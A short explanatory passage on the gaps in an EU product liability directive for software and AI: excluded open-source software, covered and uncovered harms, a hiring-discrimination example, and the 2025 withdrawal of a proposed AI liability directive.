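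The directive leaves large gaps. It excludes free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity. It covers death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, and damage to property or data, unless the property or data is used only for work. It doesn't cover purely financial loss or discrimination alone. If a hiring tool rejects an applicant because of her sex, she would have to rely on other laws, such as those against discrimination. The European Commission had proposed a separate directive to make it easier to prove fault in cases involving AI, but withdrew it in 2025.
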